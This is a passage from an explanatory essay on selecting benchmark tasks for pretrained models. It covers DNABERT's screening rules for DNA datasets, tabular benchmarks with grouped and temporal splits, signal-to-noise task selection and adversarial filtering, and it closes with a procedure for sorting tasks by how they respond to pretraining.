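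| NTP, non-TATA promoters (accuracy) | 91.3 | 54.6 | 83.0 | 83.4 | −7.9 | No |
| All splice sites (accuracy) | 48.2 | 78.9 | 93.4 | 81.8 | −11.5 | No |

The other two datasets that were kept cover open chromatin and enhancers. All three BEND tasks that Tang, Qi and colleagues tried passed both rules. All ten histone datasets and all three splice-site datasets from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark failed. DNABERT's largest lead in the table is on H3K9me3, which the rules excluded because of either how much its results varied across seeds or how they responded to more pretraining data.

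Two of the datasets test the same task, recognising promoters without a TATA box. One comes from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark and the other, NTP, from the Genomic Benchmarks collection. DNABERT won by 1.3 points on the first and lost by 7.9 on the second. The datasets differ in sequence length and metric, and perhaps in how their builders chose the non-promoters, so the screening does not show whether pretraining helps with this kind of promoter.

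### Are the winning margins larger than the noise?

The stability cut-off is relative to the collection of datasets. About 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the rule drops roughly the noisiest sixth of any collection. If every dataset became twice as noisy, the cut-off would double and the same datasets would pass.

Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a dataset with a true spread of 1 point would fail the rule 14% of the time, and one with a true spread of 2 points would pass 39% of the time. The result also depends on what the researchers repeat. When Tang, Qi and colleagues repeated only the training on the task, the spread was 1.28 points on the histone dataset H2AFZ, which would pass, and 2.93 on H3K9ac, which would fail. When they repeated the pretraining, the spreads were 2.44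 and 1.08, so H2AFZ would fail and H3K9ac would pass.

DNABERT's leads on the two promoter datasets that were kept, 1.1 and 1.3 points, are smaller than the 1.41-point cut-off. The rules would therefore allow a win no larger than the seed spread. These wins probably aren't just noise, though, because DNABERT's average scores appear twice in the paper for each of the five retained datasets in the table, and the two values never differ by more than 0.24 points. The small networks' scores may vary more, but the stability rule uses only DNABERT's spread.

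The pretraining-data rule can also keep useless tasks. If a task's scores have no relation to the amount of pretraining data, a line fitted to five of them would still have a positive slope and an R² above 0.4 about 13% of the time.

### Another model or baseline would keep other tasks

Tang, Qi and colleagues pretrained a small version of DNABERT on human DNA, with eight layers and 256 numbers per token. They froze it and trained a convolutional network on its representations at a single learning rate. For each baseline, they trained all the weights and tried three learning rates. This comparison favours the baselines, and fine-tuning DNABERT or using a larger model might have kept some of the dropped datasets in the benchmark.

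The splice-site tasks are the clearest case of another pretrained model doing well where DNABERT did not. The rules drop all three splice-site datasets because the feed-forward network beat DNABERT on them. It probably won because the splice site is always at the same place in the sequence. But in Xu and colleagues' comparison, on an earlier version of the same benchmark, a multispecies Nucleotide Transformer came first on every splice-site task, ahead of a tuned convolutional network.

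Tang, Qi and colleagues also tested a weaker pretrained model, a small HyenaDNA, on the seven datasets that were kept. It scored 84.6 on CpG methylation and 68.2 on Enhancers Cohn, below the best baselines in the table, so using it as the reference would have removed both datasets.

The choice of baselines matters just as much. The convolutional network beat DNABERT only on NTP. If it had been the only baseline, the other five datasets where DNABERT lost would have passed this part of the rule. If the team had used only the U-Net and the feed-forward network, NTP would have passed, because DNABERT beat the better of them by 0.4 points.

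The convolutional network was also at a disadvantage because it read BPE tokens instead of single letters. Karpinsky and colleagues had found that BPE tokens make such networks much worse at recognising splice sites, which may explain why it scored only 48.2 on all splice sites. A version that read single letters might also close the gaps of about a point on the two retained promoter datasets.

### Why the screening is circular

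DNABERT scored 0.8 points below the best baseline on average across the 13 datasets in the table, but the same model scored 3.1 points above it on the five the benchmark kept. (These averages are rough because they mix three metrics.) If a benchmark drops every task where pretrained models lose to a baseline, they must win on the rest, so those wins can't be evidence that pretraining is useful.

The same rule would create an apparent benefit even if pretraining did nothing. Suppose its true effect is zero on every task, and the measured differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. About half of the tasks would show a gain by luck. If the designers keep only those, the average gain is

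2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6 points

Rerunning the retained tasks with new seeds would bring the average back to about zero. But if the pretrained model's losses to the baseline are real, new seeds don't help, because the rule has removed the tasks that show where pretraining fails.

Tang, Qi and colleagues suggest that the datasets on which DNABERT lost to a baseline may be too simple or biased. That is possible, but a baseline can also win for several other reasons, including a poor pretrained model, and their rules can't be used to tell which reason applies.

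### Tables with harder splits

A benchmark can favour pretrained models even if nobody looks at the scores when choosing the tasks. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) argue that this has happened with tabular data, such as spreadsheets of patients or transactions. They say standard benchmarks consist mostly of tasks on which pretrained models already excel and leave out the hardest ones.

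TabArena is one such benchmark. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes its 51 tasks as hand-picked to avoid problems such as leaked answers and wrong labels. All of them are IID tasks, meaning the test rows are a random sample from the same pool as the training rows. But a bank wants to detect fraud in next month's transactions, and a hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. The first case calls for a temporal split, where the test rows come later than the training rows, and the second calls for a grouped split, where the test rows come from hospitals or customers the model has never seen.

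Purucker and colleagues built a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, by checking 1,128 datasets and keeping 142. Their criteria include having at least 100 training rows, representing a real application and not duplicating another dataset. They also require tabular models to be a competitive choice for the task, whether or not the best model is pretrained.

They then compared three pretrained models with eight others, including neural networks and methods based on decision trees. The pretrained models take the training table and the new rows as input and make predictions without changing their weights. These models were significantly better than the other eight on half of the datasets, and at least one of them tied with the best of the eight on another 20%. They were clearly worse on the remaining 42 datasets.

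A regression across the datasets linked these losses to grouped splits and to training sets with more than 100,000 rows. Pretrained models also did poorly on temporal tasks, but this seems to be because 57% of those tasks are that large, compared with 8% of the others. A benchmark of only small IID tables would not have revealed either weakness.

The comparison has some biases against the pretrained models. Purucker and colleagues tried 25 settings for each traditional model and combined the results, but did not tune or fine-tune the pretrained ones. Their way of preparing grouped data also hurt TabPFN-2.6, one of the pretrained models. But some of the researchers helped develop TabPFN-2.6 or TabICLv2, another pretrained model, so they had little reason to exaggerate the pretrained models' weaknesses.

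The choice of train-test split alone can change how models rank. On two grouped datasets, Purucker and colleagues replaced the grouped split with a random one and compared the two model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was only 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. Designers should therefore choose a split that suits the application before they see which models win.

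### A test that only ranks pretraining methods

The best defence of dropping tasks is that some benchmarks exist only to compare pretraining methods, and a task on which pretraining makes no difference adds only noise to that comparison. The remaining tasks can show which method is better, but not how much pretraining would help on an average task.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, selected tasks for this purpose. They wanted to compare ways of cleaning web text for pretraining, so they trained language models that were identical except for their data, in nine languages. They kept a task if it met four conditions:

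- Scores rise as training continues.
- Differences between models are large compared with the noise.
- Scores are better than guessing early in training.
- The order of the models stays consistent from one stage of training to the next.

Of 197 candidate tasks, 84 passed. Penedo and colleagues measured these properties on models trained on existing datasets, not on their new one, so the selection didn't depend on whether their own data performed better. They also tested the finished method on languages they hadn't used to design it.

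Other developers use similar rules. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a Finnish benchmark, uses Kendall's τ to compare model rankings at consecutive stages of pretraining. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which presents a small Hindi model, keeps benchmarks whose scores rise steadily during pretraining.

These rules don't guarantee that a task predicts what users care about. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares language models' scores before and after fine-tuning on instructions. On two reading tasks, WiC and MultiRC, the correlations between the two scores were below 0.3 or negative. A task can therefore track pretraining yet poorly predict which model will be better after fine-tuning.

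Tang, Qi and colleagues mostly use their seven datasets to compare pretraining methods, which is a legitimate use. For example, they added an easy task to DNABERT's pretraining, predicting the letters on the opposite DNA strand. The average score was 82.69, compared with 82.10 when they only lowered the learning rate, though this 0.59-point difference is small.

But even here, their rule has the drawback of removing tasks on which DNABERT is weak, so a new method that fixed DNABERT's weakness on splice sites would get no credit for it. A rule that keeps a task if *any* of several pretraining methods improves results on it would avoid this.

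### Selecting by signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on which model wins. They studied a common decision in language-model development. A developer trains small models on several collections of text, picks the collection that gives the best score, and uses it for a large model. A benchmark is useful for this if the small models rank the collections in the same order as the large ones. Heineman and colleagues define

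signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

where a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. If models score between 40 and 50 and a typical model varies by 0.5 between checkpoints, the ratio is about 20. If the model varies by 5, the ratio is about 2, and the order of the models is much less reliable.

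They tested this on models trained on 25 collections of text. For each benchmark they measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that ranked in the same order whether the models trained on them were small or large. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

The ratio can also improve a benchmark that is already in use. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Heineman and colleagues raised its decision accuracy by 2.6 points by keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios. They also suggest that a low ratio may reveal bad questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance, so this is only weak evidence.

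Sometimes changing the metric is better than dropping the task, because a task that looks useless under one metric can be useful under another. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, small models rarely get the final answer right. When Heineman and colleagues scored exact answers, the small models ordered only 46% of the pairs correctly, no better than chance. When they instead scored the probability each model gave to the correct answer, the figure rose to 77%.

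By this kind of measure, NTP looks like a good dataset. The convolutional network and DNABERT score 7.9 points apart, far more than the variation across random seeds that Tang, Qi and colleagues allow. A benchmark meant to find the best model for recognising promoters should keep it.

But a task can have high signal without being valid. A shortcut that only some models learn would also produce a wide range of scores, as would a single failed run. On NTP, the U-Net's score of 54.6, which is close to guessing, more than quadruples the range. Heineman and colleagues limit their claims to predicting large models from small ones, and their noise measure covers only variation during training.

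### Removing what a model already solves

Adversarial filtering does roughly the opposite of the DNA rules, since it removes examples that a chosen model gets right. It usually works on single examples instead of whole tasks. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, study a version called AFLite, which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of pronoun puzzles. It works as follows:

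1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small part of the dataset, set that part aside, and use the model to compute a representation of every other example.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the most predictable examples, then repeat from step 2 until the dataset reaches its target size or few predictable examples remain.

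If a simple classifier repeatedly gets an example right, it is probably using shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset with many shortcuts, using representations from three models, including RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

| Accuracy, % | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM, an older network | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
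| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Filtering removed shortcuts, and the accuracy of the classifier that saw only the hypothesis fell by up to 23.5 points, though it stayed well above the one-third expected from guessing. Models trained on filtered data also did better on HANS, a separate test designed to detect reliance on overlapping words. But human accuracy fell by up to 10.3 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove examples that are simply easy.

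The choice of filtering model also changed the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa led by 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT but by only 5.6 on the data filtered with RoBERTa, so each model did relatively worse on the data it was used to filter.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering because a model can do well on the filtered test by making different mistakes from the model used for filtering, rather than fewer mistakes. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 examples wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. If the designers keep only the 100 examples that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

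Bowman and Dahl's other objection is that filtering can remove whole skills that a task requires, just because the filtering model has mastered them. A later model could then lack one of those skills without scoring any lower. Filtering can also remove whole tasks. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, excluded most of the submitted tasks because BERT already matched human annotators on them.

Bowman and Dahl recommend fixing the underlying problems directly, with tests that cover the full range of relevant language, reliable labels, enough examples to detect real differences, and measures that discourage social bias. None of these depends on how well a particular model performs. The same approach would also improve the DNA rules, which favour the model they use as a reference, much as adversarial filtering penalises the model it uses.

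### A procedure for sorting tasks

Beating a small network and responding to pretraining are different things. A task responds to pretraining if pretrained weights do better than random weights in the same architecture. Designers who want such tasks should therefore select them by the gain over random weights, and use the small networks to show whether the gain makes pretraining worthwhile. They could proceed as follows:

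1. **State the claim.** "Method A is a better way to pretrain than method B" needs tasks that respond to pretraining. "Pretraining is worth using on DNA" needs a fair sample of the tasks that biologists have.
2. **Fix the baselines and cut-offs in advance.** The plan should name the small networks, the trivial predictors and the hand-made features, and give both sides the same number of tuning trials. It should also set the smallest difference that matters and say what happens when a network fails to train.
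3. **Run every control with several seeds.** These include copies of each pretrained model with random weights, both frozen and trained from scratch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points when the seed spread is σ, researchers need about 16σ²/δ² runs of each model. Using several pretrained models makes it less likely that one poor model will decide the result.
4. **Sort the tasks into three groups.** A task responds to pretraining if at least one pretrained model reliably gains more than the chosen difference. It doesn't respond if the gains are reliably smaller than that for all of them. It is broken if it has a fault that doesn't depend on who wins, such as wrong labels, a shortcut or a metric that fails on a repeat of the experiment. A task also belongs with the broken ones if its scores are still too noisy when the planned runs are finished.
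5. **Publish all three groups.** Every task should appear with its baseline scores and the reason for its place. The designers should measure the final scores with new seeds, and preferably on models that played no part in the sorting.

A benchmark for ranking pretraining methods would then use only the tasks that respond to pretraining. Anyone who wants to know whether pretraining is worthwhile would also use the tasks that don't. If the designers keep a task instead of deleting it, they can move it to another group if later models improve on it.

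### Three DNA datasets, sorted provisionally

CpG methylation passed both original rules. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) describes the task as predicting whether certain sites in the DNA carry a methyl mark in seven human cell lines. DNABERT beat the best baseline by 4.4 points, and its score rose with the amount of pretraining data, so pretraining probably helps on this task. But Greco and Rawlik changed the ranking of models on this BEND dataset just by shuffling the examples properly. The designers should therefore shuffle the examples the same way, then run DNABERT again with pretrained and random weights before confirming that the task stays in the benchmark.

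NTP is harder to classify, because DNABERT's loss to the convolutional network doesn't show that pretraining is useless there. If a frozen DNABERT with random weights also scored about 83, NTP would belong with the tasks that don't respond to pretraining, at least for this model. If it scored 70, pretraining would have added 13 points, and NTP would belong with the tasks that do, even though the convolutional network reached 91.3. The U-Net also needs to be trained again, because it scored near chance. DNABERT won on the similar promoter dataset, so it would be worth checking whether the non-promoters in NTP contain an easy cue.

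H3K4me2, a histone dataset from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, failed the stability rule with a seed spread of 3.81 points. By the formula in step 3, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 58 runs of each model, and a 5-point difference about ten. With a budget of ten runs, the dataset could still reveal a large difference between pretraining methods, but not a small one. The noise may come from how Tang, Qi and colleagues trained the network on top of DNABERT, since the spread was only 1.66 points when they repeated the pretraining instead. Until someone tries a more stable training method, the designers should list the dataset as too noisy under the current method, not as badly labeled.
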